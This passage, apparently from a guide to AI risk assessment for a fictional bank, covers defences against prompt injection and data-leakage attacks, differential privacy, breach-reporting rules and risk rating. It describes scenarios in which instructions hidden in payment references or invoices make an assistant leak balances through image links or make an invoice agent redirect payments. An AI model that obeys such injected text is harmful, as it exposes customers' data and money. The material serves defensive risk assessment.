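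Training a language model to refuse requests for personal details is weak protection because the details remain in the model. An attacker who rephrases the request or uses a jailbreak may still get them.

Coarser outputs are still worth using because they are cheap to introduce. The bank should apply them to both the brokers' screen and the data feed, then repeat the income test. If the attacker still guesses about 70% of income bands correctly, the coarser outputs have provided little protection.

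#### Limiting and logging queries

A limit of 100 queries a day would stop a broker's employee from profiling thousands of borrowers, but someone trying to work out which of five income bands one borrower falls into needs only five queries. C therefore needs a limit for each applicant as well as each user. It could score an application once, rescore it freely if the loan amount changes, and require a document if the income changes. Honest brokers would lose some freedom to test "what if" cases.

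Logs help only if the bank can trace each query to a person. Staff at some of the brokerages share logins, which would hide who sent the queries and let an attacker spread them among colleagues' ordinary work. FINRA recommends unique credentials for this reason. The logs will contain applicants' details, so the bank has to protect the logs like any other customer information. FINRA notes that brokers that rely on security logs to comply with Regulation S-P's safeguards rule must keep them for at least three years.

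#### Separating access by customer

The database should restrict A's account lookup and its search of stored embeddings to the signed-in customer. A system prompt that tells A not to discuss other customers is only another instruction that an attacker can try to override.

### Differential privacy

In the usual method of training with differential privacy, the software measures how each record would change the model at each step, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. For any two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results, the method guarantees that:

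Pr(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from *D′* is in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions, which designers usually set far below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee leads directly to a bound on membership inference. Let *S* be all the results that would make an attacker say "this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of a result in *S* is the true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

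true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

In the earlier example, an attacker has 10,000 names, of which 100 are in C's training data. At ε = 2, the attack would correctly identify fewer than one of the 100 on average and wrongly flag about ten others, so at most 7% of the people it flagged would be in the data. This bound holds for every attacker, a guarantee that no injection filter can provide. At ε = 8, the bound rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less successful than it allows. A vendor who says that a model "uses differential privacy" without stating ε has therefore not given the bank enough information.

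#### Whose record the guarantee protects

The vendor must also say what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single messages and a customer wrote 30 of them, the ε for that customer can be 30 times as large. An ε of 2 would then become 60, which is too weak to give meaningful protection. For a model trained on chats, the bank should ask for a guarantee that covers everything one customer wrote. It should also ask which training the guarantee covers, because private fine-tuning does not protect the data used in the model's original training.

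#### What it costs in accuracy

Noise makes models less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grows as ε falls. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in 2025, had an ε of 2 for each passage of about 1,000 tokens. Google found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model privately generally reduces accuracy less than training one privately from scratch.

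A general language benchmark is a poor guide to how a credit model will perform. The bank should train C on the same loan files at several values of ε and count how many extra defaults each version misses. It should also compare the results across groups of borrowers. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. In lending, this could mean worse decisions for the borrowers whom membership inference already exposes most, and possibly a breach of fair-lending law.

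Differential privacy would do little about C's main weakness, because the guarantee allows a model to learn general relations such as the one between income and score. Adding enough noise to blur that relation would also spoil C's predictions. Fredrikson and colleagues had this problem with their warfarin model in 2014. When they made the privacy setting strict enough to stop the inversion attack, simulated patients faced higher risks of stroke, bleeding and death from poor dosing.

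### Where a control for one attack does nothing for the other

A control protects only the stage at which it acts. Differential privacy acts during training, so it cannot protect a balance that A retrieves afterwards. An injection filter scans text for instructions, so it will miss someone trying to infer a borrower's income by sending C ordinary numbers in the correct fields.

| Control | Against prompt injection | Against data leakage attacks |
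|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Stops some known attacks | May block some extraction prompts; does nothing for C |
| Fixed steps and source checks | Stop injected text from choosing actions or accounts | None |
| Closing outside links | Stops data from leaving by that route | None, since the attacker reads the answers directly |
| Access separated by customer | Limits which records an injection can reach | Protects stored embeddings, but not records used in training |
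| Query limits and logs | Make it harder to practise attacks unnoticed | Slow down repeated queries and expose them |
| Coarser scores | None | Reduce what each query reveals |
| No customer data in training | None | Stops memorisation, but not inversion from general patterns |
| Differential privacy | None | Limits membership inference and memorisation |

A vendor's statement that a product has "AI security controls" should therefore lead to a question about which attack each one addresses.

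### Controls for the three systems

#### System A

The bank should make A's chat window show plain text only, and tie the account lookup to the signed-in customer. Ordinary code can display the list of transactions beside the chat, so the language model never reads the reference lines that outsiders write. A could not then explain what a payment was for, but the customer could still read the reference line. The contract should bar the vendor from training on the chats and require it to delete them after an agreed period.

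Someone with a customer's password, or a manipulated AI agent acting for the customer, could still obtain the customer's balance. A stranger could still use a payment reference to tell the customer to ring a false number, though the message would no longer appear to be advice from the bank. The model could also give wrong answers without any attack. It may already contain some customer information if the vendor has trained it on past chats.

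#### System B

For B, the bank should replace the agent that chooses its own actions with fixed code, and use the model only to read invoices. The account number should come from the verified supplier file, and the payment software should reject any other. The bank should remove B's permission to change supplier records. When a supplier reports new bank details, an employee should call the supplier on a phone number already on file, never the one in the message. B's emails should use standard wording and go only to addresses on file.

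The bank would still be exposed to a false or inflated invoice in a real supplier's name, though the money would go to that supplier and the bank could probably recover it. Matching invoices to purchase orders would catch many such invoices. A fraudster who had registered as a supplier, or who controlled both a supplier's email and phone, could still get paid. These are old frauds, and the bank's existing payment controls should cover them.

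#### System C

Each employee of a broker should have a separate login, and C should return a risk band through both the screen and the feed. The bank should limit changes to the income on each application, write refusal reasons in words without numerical weights, and set an alert for near-identical queries. Differential privacy is a lower priority unless a later membership test shows that C has memorised individual borrowers.

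A patient employee, or several working together, could still use C to guess a borrower's income more accurately than they could without it. So could anyone who stole a copy of C, since the query limits would not apply to the copy. The bank can restrict who can download C, but removing the relation between income and default would make C useless for lending.

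## Deciding when a successful attack must be reported and who bears the loss

When an attack gets past the controls, the bank has to decide, sometimes within hours, whether the law requires it to report the incident. Under most of the rules, this depends on who obtained the information or how much harm followed. Prompt injection works through access that the AI system already has, so a security team that looks only for stolen passwords and malicious software could wrongly conclude that nothing reportable has happened.

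### What triggers each duty

The FTC first proposed that its Safeguards Rule require notice of a "security event", meaning unauthorised access to a system or its information, or disruption or misuse of either. Kelley Drye's *Safeguards Snafu?* explains that the final rule instead covers the acquisition of unencrypted customer information without the authorisation of the person it concerns. System A's permission to read a customer's balance therefore does not matter, because the customer never agreed that a stranger could have it. Encrypting the database would not take the disclosure outside the rule either, because System A receives the records decrypted.

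Regulation S-P applies when someone has accessed or used sensitive customer information "without authorization". This probably includes an attacker who obtains records through a broker's assistant, even if the assistant was authorised to read them, because the attacker was not. Similarly, a clerk's permission to read a customer's file does not extend to a caller who tricks the clerk into reading it out.

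New York's Part 500 distinguishes a "cybersecurity event" from a "cybersecurity incident", and a firm has to report only incidents. Almost any attempted injection is an event, because that term includes misuse. NYDFS defines an incident as an event that requires notice to another government or supervisory body, is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of normal operations, or puts ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems. A firm therefore has to check its other reporting duties before it can decide whether Part 500 requires a report.

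The OCC's version of the federal bank regulators' joint rule defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The joint rule does not mention authorisation or intrusion. A bank must report an incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to, so a leak can be serious for customers without meeting this test. Many of these leaks are still reportable because the same regulators told banks, in guidance issued in 2005, to report unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

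Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach does require a security failure. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)* notes that unlawful data processing is not a breach if no security incident occurs. An injection that makes System A send a balance to a stranger should qualify, because it bypasses the bank's limits on who can see the record. It is less clear whether a breach occurs when a broker's employee uses permitted queries to System C to guess a borrower's income.

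DORA requires firms to report "major" incidents. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may cause data losses, or meets at least two other thresholds. These include costs above €100,000 and effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Because there is no intrusion, a firm might dispute whether an injected instruction gave the attacker "access" to its systems.

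| Rule | Trigger | Threshold or exception | Who receives notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Unauthorised "acquisition of unencrypted customer information" | At least 500 consumers | FTC | As soon as possible, at most 30 days after discovery |
| Regulation S-P | Sensitive customer information "accessed or used without authorization", or reasonably likely to have been | None if an investigation finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is not reasonably likely | Affected individuals | As soon as practicable, at most 30 days after becoming aware |
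| New York, section 500.17 | "Cybersecurity incident" | One of the three conditions above | NYDFS | As promptly as possible, at most 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| Federal bank regulators' joint rule | "Computer-security incident" that becomes a "notification incident" | Material disruption or degradation, actual or reasonably likely | Bank's federal regulator | As soon as possible, at most 36 hours after determining that it occurred |
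| Federal bank regulators' 2005 guidance | Unauthorised access to or use of sensitive customer information | Customers need notice if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible | Federal regulator, and customers where warranted | As soon as possible |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | "Personal data breach" | None if a risk to people is unlikely; individuals need notice only if the risk is high | Data protection authority, and individuals where the risk is high | Authority: 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; individuals: without undue delay |
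| DORA | "Major ICT-related incident" | Critical services affected, plus the further conditions above | Financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying it as major, at most 24 hours after becoming aware |

The FTC entry follows eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, the government's online text, as of August 2026, and the Regulation S-P entry follows eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information, including response programs for unauthorized access* as of June 2026. Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* gives DORA's first deadlines. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, according to IR-OS's *DORA*.

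The deadlines also start at different points. Those set by New York and the federal bank regulators start when the firm determines that a reportable incident has occurred, which gives it some time to investigate. The FTC's starts when any employee, officer or agent, other than the culprit, knows of the event. If a call-centre worker at a mortgage lender learns on Friday that the lender's AI assistant has sent customers' records to a stranger, the 30 days probably start that Friday, even if the security team doesn't hear about it until Tuesday.

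The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) confirms that this was not yet law in August 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that by late October the member states had agreed only on their negotiating position, and talks could not begin until Parliament had settled its own. A firm should therefore keep working to 72 hours. The proposal would not change DORA's deadlines.

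### Whether a leaked inference counts

Suppose an attacker uses C to guess a borrower's income, or to work out that the borrower's file was in the training data. The attacker has not copied a file, so it is unclear whether they have obtained customer information.

#### The US rules

The FTC's definitions favour the borrower because they cover what a person writes on a loan application, which normally includes income, and "the fact that an individual is or has been one of your customers". A correct membership inference about C would reveal that C is or has been a customer. But "customer information" means a *record* containing such facts, and the rule does not specify whether a model or its output is a record.

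On the narrow reading, the attacker has acquired only a score. The income is an estimate that may be wrong, and the loan file never left the bank. Similarly, someone who guesses a neighbour's salary from their job and address has not acquired a record from the neighbour's employer.

On the wide reading, a trained model can be a record, because the definition covers records in paper, electronic "or other form" and a model that has memorised a loan file holds the file's contents in coded form. Honigman's *FTC adds data breach reporting requirement to its GLB Safeguards Rule* points out that the FTC's notice duty covers more kinds of information than state breach laws do, but that comparison concerns the type of information, not whether a guess counts.

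California has gone furthest towards the wide reading. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences about a consumer can be personal information. Since January 2025 the state's privacy act has also provided that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. However, the act exempts information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, so a bank's lawyers could cite the California act only as an analogy.

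The leakage tests can help the bank choose between the readings. In the example results for C, the tester guessed incomes about equally well for borrowers inside and outside the training data, which makes the narrow reading more convincing. If the guesses had been clearly better for those inside, the bank would find it hard to argue that no customer's information had leaked. Membership inference always depends on such a difference, so the wide reading fits it better.

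Even on the wide reading, an inference may fall outside the narrower definitions. The 2005 guidance mainly concerns names or contact details combined with items such as Social Security or account numbers. Regulation S-P's definition covers information whose compromise could create a reasonably likely risk of substantial harm or inconvenience. A rough guess at someone's income would seldom meet that test, but proof that the person had been in debt counselling might.

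#### When a model contains personal data in the EU

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the board concluded that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, the likelihood of somebody extracting that person's data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of somebody obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the bank or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

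The words "for any data subject" make this test demanding. If a membership attack could reliably identify even a few unusual borrowers, C would probably fail, even if the attack performed poorly on average.

The board also rejected the argument that a guess cannot be personal data if it may be wrong. It recognised that people may obtain "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model and named membership inference as a realistic possibility. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. The assessment also has to consider someone who gets hold of the model itself, so making its outputs coarser is not enough on its own.

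A bank that calls its model anonymous must be able to show why. The board expects authorities to look for risk assessments, records of the measures taken and tests against attacks that include model inversion. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the bank has failed in its duty of accountability.

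The opinion's test concerns people whose data trained the model, so an attacker's guess about the income of someone outside the training data does not show that the model contains personal data. Even when a model does contain personal data, there is no breach without a security failure.

Later decisions have made the answer depend more on who holds the data. Freshfields explain that in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's highest court held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 follow this approach. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A storage company that holds an encrypted copy of C might be able to call it anonymous. The bank would find that much harder, since it still has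 the loan files and could match the model's answers to them.

The guidelines were open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so a bank should not rely on their exact wording. The Commission had also proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White reports that the member states want to keep the current one.

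### Who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong account

#### The bank's own agent

System B pays suppliers with the bank's money, so the rules that protect consumers from unauthorised transfers do not apply. If a hidden instruction makes B send $8,400 to a fraudster, the bank bears the loss unless it can recover the money or pass the loss to someone else. The bank will usually still owe the real supplier $8,400.

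Courts sometimes ask which business could best have prevented the fraud. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to divert a buyer's payment of about $736,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either side had failed to take ordinary care. If a fraudster had taken over a supplier's mailbox, the bank could argue that the supplier was better placed to prevent the fraud, but that argument would be weak if the bank's own tests had shown that B followed instructions in hidden text.

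The bank could also claim against B's vendor, although standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability. A claim against the fraudster's bank is less promising. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on most business transfers, that bank can generally rely on the account number it receives unless it knows that the name does not match.

The position changes if an agent can move customers' money. System A has read-only access, but if the bank let it make transfers, an injected instruction could send a consumer's savings to a stranger. Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, does not count a transfer as "unauthorized" if the bank itself initiated it. But the rule also requires banks to correct errors, including incorrect transfers, so the bank would have great difficulty leaving the loss with the customer.

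#### The customer's agent

Regulation E is much harder to apply when the customer has given a personal AI agent the password and a hostile web page makes the agent transfer money out of the account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The consumer's loss is then limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen password or card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and generally to $500 if they report it later. Losses can be higher if they do not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

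An exception applies when the consumer gave someone the means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer granted. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until they tell the bank that the transfers are no longer authorised. If the company that runs the agent counts as such a person, the consumer bears the loss.

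The customer can argue that they gave the fraudster nothing and that the fraudster initiated the transfer by manipulating the agent. The same commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. But here the fraudster never obtained the password, so neither example fits. The law also requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, and the bank may be unable to tell the agent's session from the customer's.

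Regulation E was written for people and organisations, not software. I think the customer's reading is better where an outsider supplied the instruction, because the customer did not choose the payment or the payee. A mistake by the agent with no attacker involved looks more like the case of the co-worker who exceeds their authority. Until a court or regulator decides, a bank should budget for refunding at least some of these losses. The bank's terms of service are a weak defence, because a contract cannot waive the consumer's rights under the statute.

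Business customers have less protection. Under Article 4A, a company usually bears the loss if it agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The company can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order came from neither someone it had entrusted with payments nor someone who got in through the company's systems. A company that gave its agent payment credentials would struggle to prove that.

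### Evidence that must exist before the attack

A firm may have less to report if it can show what happened in an attack. Under Regulation S-P, a broker that cannot identify whose records an attacker reached must notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the affected system, except anyone it can reasonably rule out. The FTC's rule treats unauthorised access as acquisition unless the firm has reliable evidence to the contrary. If an assistant is connected to 400,000 accounts, a firm without logs showing which ones an attacker reached could have to send 400,000 letters instead of a few hundred.

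Running the attack again cannot replace a log, because a language model may respond differently the second time. For each session or query, the bank should therefore have kept:

- the full prompt, including the system prompt in force at the time
- the retrieved content as the model received it, and the original file, since hidden text may disappear in conversion
- every tool call, with its inputs, its result and whether the software blocked it
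- the output, and any outside address that the chat window contacted
- the model's version, its settings and the permissions it had
- who sent the query, when, and through which login.

For C, the last item and the exact score returned matter most, because the bank can use them to work out what the answers revealed about each borrower.

The law already requires some of this. The FTC's rule requires firms to log authorised users' activity, and Part 500 requires them to monitor it. Part 500 also requires incident plans to provide for a root cause analysis, which explains how and why an event happened and how the firm will prevent a recurrence. The bank would need to know which text caused the model's mistake and why the payment software accepted the result, because saying only that the model made a mistake would not be an adequate explanation.

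These logs are a second store of customer information, and a thief who stole a year of them might obtain more than A could have disclosed. The bank can reduce this risk by encrypting the logs, keeping the key elsewhere and letting only investigators read them. It can also replace each retrieved record with a reference to a dated copy in the main database, provided it keeps that copy for as long as the log.

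The bank also needs a fixed retention period for its logs. A week is too short, because customers may not notice a false payment until their next statement. Keeping everything forever conflicts with the duty to dispose of information the bank no longer needs. Staff should also be careful about asking an AI tool to summarise the logs, since they still contain the injected instruction.

### Two incidents at the invented bank

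Suppose that New York chartered the bank and that it has 400,000 customers.

#### System A discloses 600 customers' records

A fraudster sends a penny to each of 600 customers, with an instruction in the payment reference. When the customers ask A about recent transactions, A follows the instruction and sends their names, account numbers and balances to the fraudster in the web address of an image, as in the EchoLeak attack. The bank confirms this at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday and turns A off.

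The joint federal rule probably does not require a report within 36 hours. The attack caused actual harm to confidentiality, so it is a computer-security incident, but the bank can still serve its customers by phone and through its website. The answer would change if turning A off left a large share of customers unable to use their accounts.

The 2005 guidance does apply, because names with account numbers are sensitive customer information. The bank should tell its federal regulator as soon as possible. It should also write to the 600 customers, since someone who went to this trouble to collect their details may well misuse them.

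New York's reporting duty depends on whether the bank is required to notify another government body. The guidance interprets binding standards, although the bank could argue that guidance itself requires nothing. New York's general breach law may separately require notice to state officials if the account numbers alone would give someone access to the accounts. The bank should report to NYDFS by 10 a.m. on Friday, because an unnecessary report would do it little harm and a late one could be a violation.

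The FTC's rule does not cover banks. A mortgage lender with the same incident would have to notify the FTC within 30 days, because 600 customers is above the threshold of 500. If the lender could prove from its logs that the image had loaded for only 480 customers, the incident would fall below the threshold. A broker under Regulation S-P would have to notify the affected customers within 30 days, however many there were, unless it could show that substantial harm was unlikely.

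An EU bank would have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. It would probably have to notify the customers too, since criminals could use the details for convincing fraud. Under DORA, the bank would first have to decide whether A supports a critical service. If so, the cautious course is to treat the theft as malicious access and report it within four hours of classifying it as major.

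#### A researcher infers who was in System C's loan data

A researcher borrows a brokerage login and tests 1,000 people whose details came from another source. The researcher names 30 of them as past borrowers, is right about 27, and sends the bank the results.

The attack has not disrupted the bank, so the joint federal rule requires no report. The 2005 guidance does not call for one either, because the results contain no account numbers or similar details. In New York the attack is probably a cybersecurity event, since the researcher misused a login, but it meets none of the three conditions for an incident. The bank should still record the attack, replace the shared logins and run the full membership test. If the researcher demanded money for silence and the bank paid, section 500.17 would require the bank to tell NYDFS within 24 hours of paying.

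A finance company under the FTC's rule would not have to report an attack affecting 27 people on either reading of "customer information". The choice of reading matters much more if the researcher also downloaded C. The researcher might then have acquired information about every borrower the model had memorised, which could exceed 500 people, on the wide reading, but still about none on the narrow one. The company would be wise to ask its lawyers which reading applies before the 30 days run out, and to count how many borrowers a membership attack can identify with confidence.

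In the EU, the names of the 27 borrowers are personal data. The use of a borrowed login probably counts as a breach of security. If the researcher deletes the results, the bank might reasonably decide that the borrowers are unlikely to be at risk, and it would then document the breach without notifying the authority. If C had been trained only on customers in debt counselling, the bank should notify the authority. In either case, the bank could no longer call C anonymous, so it would need a lawful basis for keeping and using the model and would have to answer any borrower who asked it to erase their data.

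## Rating the risk and recording the assessment

The bank now knows how each system can fail, what the controls leave exposed and which failures it would have to report. The board needs a short list of ratings based on these findings to help it decide what to fix and what to accept. New York's Part 500 requires a firm's chief information security officer to report to the board in writing at least once a year on material cyber risks and plans to fix serious shortcomings. The firm must also have written criteria for rating risks and describe how it will reduce or accept each one. The regulation does not prescribe a rating scale.

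### Choosing between a matrix and a number

In a risk matrix, the assessor gives each risk a level for likelihood and another for impact, then reads the rating from a grid. The levels mean little unless the firm defines them. The invented bank might use these:

| Chance in a year | Low impact: under $100,000, no harm to customers | Medium impact: $100,000 to $1 million, or harm to some customers | High impact: over $1 million, or harm to thousands of customers |
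|---|---|---|---|
| High: over 30% | Medium | High | High |
| Medium: 5% to 30% | Low | Medium | High |
| Low: under 5% | Low | Low | Medium |

The alternative is a numerical estimate, which multiplies the expected number of losses in a year by the average cost of each.

A matrix suits risks with very little incident data. Banks rarely publish details of attacks on their AI systems, so nobody can look up how often an invoice agent pays a fraudster. An assessor might be able to defend a likelihood of "between 5% and 30%" when there is too little data to support a figure as precise as "17%". A matrix can also include harm that has no obvious price, such as exposing someone's debts.

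However, such broad levels can put risks in the wrong order. Under the bank's grid, a 6% chance of losing $110,000 rates medium and a 4% chance of losing $900,000 rates low, even though the second risk costs more than five times as much on average ($36,000 a year against $6,600). Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can do worse than random choice when the likelier risks are also the less costly ones. This may well apply to the bank, since false payments are fairly likely and mass disclosures are rare.

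An assessor who calculates a dollar figure for the risk has to write down every assumption, so a reader who doubts one can change it and recalculate. The board can also compare the figure with the price of a control. Scarce incident data matters less when a test can supply one of the inputs, as it can for System B. But directors may remember the figure and forget how much of it was guesswork.

The bank can calculate a risk where it has at least one measured input, use judgement elsewhere, and place every result in the same grid. It doesn't need a separate scale for AI. The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November (OCC, 2026), does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk a board is willing to take) for AI or add their AI risks into one total. The bank can list B's false payments beside its other payment fraud, so that directors can compare them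 with what it already loses to forged invoices.

### Calculating System B's payment losses

Suppose the bank has repaired B's approval screen so that the clerk sees the account number, but has not yet replaced the agent with fixed code. All four inputs here are invented:

- Fraudsters send 200 hostile invoices a year.
- Each has a 1% chance of making B draft a false payment, which is the upper bound from 300 clean trials.
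- The clerk catches 90% of false payments, so 10% go through.
- Each false payment costs the bank $40,000 after any recovery.

The calculation is then:

expected losses a year = 200 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.2

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)^200 ≈ 18%

average cost a year = 0.2 × $40,000 = $8,000

An average of 0.2 losses a year is one every five years. In the bank's grid, an 18% chance is medium and a $40,000 loss is low, so the risk rates low. The 1% is the worst rate consistent with the test, which makes the estimate cautious on that point. It may not be cautious on the others, so the assessor should change them one at a time:

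| Change to the inputs | Expected losses a year | Chance of at least one | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 18% | $8,000 |
| Clerk catches 76% | 0.48 | 38% | $19,200 |
| Clerk catches 50% | 1 | 63% | $40,000 |
| Attack success rate is 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% | $800 |
| Attack success rate is 26% | 5.2 | Over 99% | $208,000 |

If the clerk catches only half of the false payments, the cost rises fivefold and the rating moves from low to medium. This could realistically happen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best screen caught only about 76% of unsafe requests. The bank's own figure might come from a test in which the clerk caught 18 of 20 false payments planted in the queue. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 72%.

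If the 300 trials were really ten invoices sent 30 times each, the upper bound would rise to 26%, as the last row shows. The quality of the test therefore affects the answer more than the clerk does. The row also exposes a fault in the grid, which gives five losses a year the same medium rating as one if the assessor enters the cost of a single loss. Entering the yearly total of $208,000 makes the rating high, so the bank should use yearly totals for losses that can recur.

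The estimate also helps the board decide what to buy. A better screen that raised the clerk's catch rate from 50% to 90% would save about $32,000 a year. A rule in the payment software that rejects any account not on file would probably save more, because it does not depend on the clerk's attention.

An average of 0.2 losses a year could also mean that the bank loses nothing for 49 years and then makes ten false payments in the fiftieth, at a cost of $400,000. Losses could cluster like this because a fraudster who finds an invoice that works will probably send it again. The board should see an estimate for a bad year beside the average.

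#### A separate line for mass disclosure

B can also read supplier records and send email. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an injected instruction will make B email the whole supplier file to an outsider. Suppose too that this would cost $2 million in legal claims, notices to sole traders and checks on every supplier's account. The average cost would be $20,000 a year.

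Adding this to the $8,000 for false payments gives $28,000, an amount the bank is unlikely to lose in any given year. In most years it would lose nothing, and in a very bad one it would lose $2 million. A board that could easily absorb the loss from false payments might not be willing to risk losing $2 million. The two risks also need different controls, since checking account numbers in the payment software does not stop an email. If they are recorded on separate lines, the payment risk rates low and the disclosure risk rates medium.

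The 1% is also much less well supported than the figures for payments because it didn't come from a test. The assessor might give a range instead, such as 0.1% to 2%, which makes the average cost $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

The bank should be careful about subtracting expected insurance payouts from any of these figures. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in how standard policies cover generative AI. A policy that pays only when someone has broken into a system might not cover a payment that B drafted with its own permissions.

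### Rating System C

The tests of C, the credit-default model, measured fairly well what an attacker could learn. In the example results, the tester guessed about 70% of borrowers' income bands correctly with C, compared with 56% without it. But the bank does not know how many brokers' employees would try this, what it would cost a borrower, or how a regulator would treat an inferred income. The bank could not defend a dollar figure calculated by multiplying guesses for all three.

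The bank should therefore rate C in words and give its reasons:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker's employee infers borrowers' incomes | Medium: shared logins and a detailed score | Medium: harm to some borrowers, uncertain legal position | Medium |
| An outsider finds out who had a loan | Low, until the membership test is complete: the income test found no sign of memorisation | Medium: harm to some borrowers, though usually slight | Low |
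| Someone steals a copy of C | Low: few staff can download it | High: query limits would not protect any borrower | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and another competent assessor might differ by one level. The assessor should record this, along with the evidence that would change each rating. For the first risk, that evidence would come from repeating the income test once C's new controls are in place. If the result barely changes, the rating should stay at medium despite the money spent on the controls.

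### What the record should contain

Another assessor should be able to repeat the test from the record and understand why the bank accepted the result. An entry for B might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example for System B |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model, text converter, supplier records, payment connection, approval screen and outgoing email |
| Version tested | The vendor's release number, the exact model version, and dated copies of the bank's instructions and B's permissions |
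| Method | 300 different attacks across every entry path, three runs each; two testers with a week and full documentation; 200 clean invoices; 20 false payments planted in the clerk's queue |
| Results | No attack succeeded, giving an upper bound of 1%; B handled 194 clean invoices correctly; the clerk caught 18 planted payments |
| Controls | Clerk's approval is in place; the account check in the payment software is due in March |
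| Residual risk | False payments: low, about $8,000 a year, or $22,000 if the clerk catches only 72%. Mass disclosure: medium |
| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, until 31 March |
| Reassess if | The vendor changes the model; B gets a new tool or source; a false payment leaves the bank; researchers publish an attack on the product |

The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to reduce it, for example by paying for a control or turning B off. It should not be a tester, who lacks that authority, or a vendor, who has an interest in the answer. The acceptance should also have an expiry date, because a risk that a manager tolerates for three months while waiting for a repair can easily become permanent.

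The OCC groups testing, documentation and audit under "assurance", which it describes as evidence that controls continue to work. The bank could therefore add to its record the results of the fixed tests it reruns after each change, so that the record covers the whole year.

Some triggers come from outside the bank. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that New York's regulator counts launches of powerful new AI models among the market developments that can require a firm to update its risk assessment. These launches are now frequent, and most will not require a new test of B. The bank can write a dated note on whether a new model changes its assumptions, such as the number or quality of hostile invoices it expects.

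The full text of the successful attacks should stay in a separate file with restricted access. The assessment record goes to the board, auditors and examiners, and anyone who read the attacks there could use them to defraud the bank.

### New York's annual certification

Section 500.17(b) requires a firm under Part 500 to tell the New York Department of Financial Services by 15 April each year whether it materially complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year. The firm can certify that it did if it has enough data and documents to demonstrate this. Otherwise it must file an acknowledgment that names each section it did not comply with, describes the failure, and gives a timetable for remediation or confirms that remediation is complete. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign either document, and the firm must keep the supporting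 records for five years.

The signatories are certifying compliance with the regulation, not that the bank's systems have no weaknesses, which nobody could honestly certify for a system built on a language model. But section 500.5 requires firms to remedy vulnerabilities in good time and to prioritise the riskiest, so it matters what the bank did once it knew about a weakness.

Suppose a test in March 2026 showed that notes saved in supplier records could make B redirect payments three times in ten. If the bank turned off saved notes in April and retested B, the weakness would not prevent the bank from certifying. The bank could probably also certify if it kept the notes, added an account check that stopped the false payments, and had a named executive accept the remaining risk and give reasons.

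If the bank rated the weakness high and then did nothing until December, the two officers would find it very hard to sign, because their own files would show that they knew. The bank's lawyers would have to decide whether one neglected weakness makes the failure material, but a flaw that lets strangers redirect payments may well do so. A repair in January 2027 would not change the answer for 2026, although the bank could report the completed repair in its acknowledgment.

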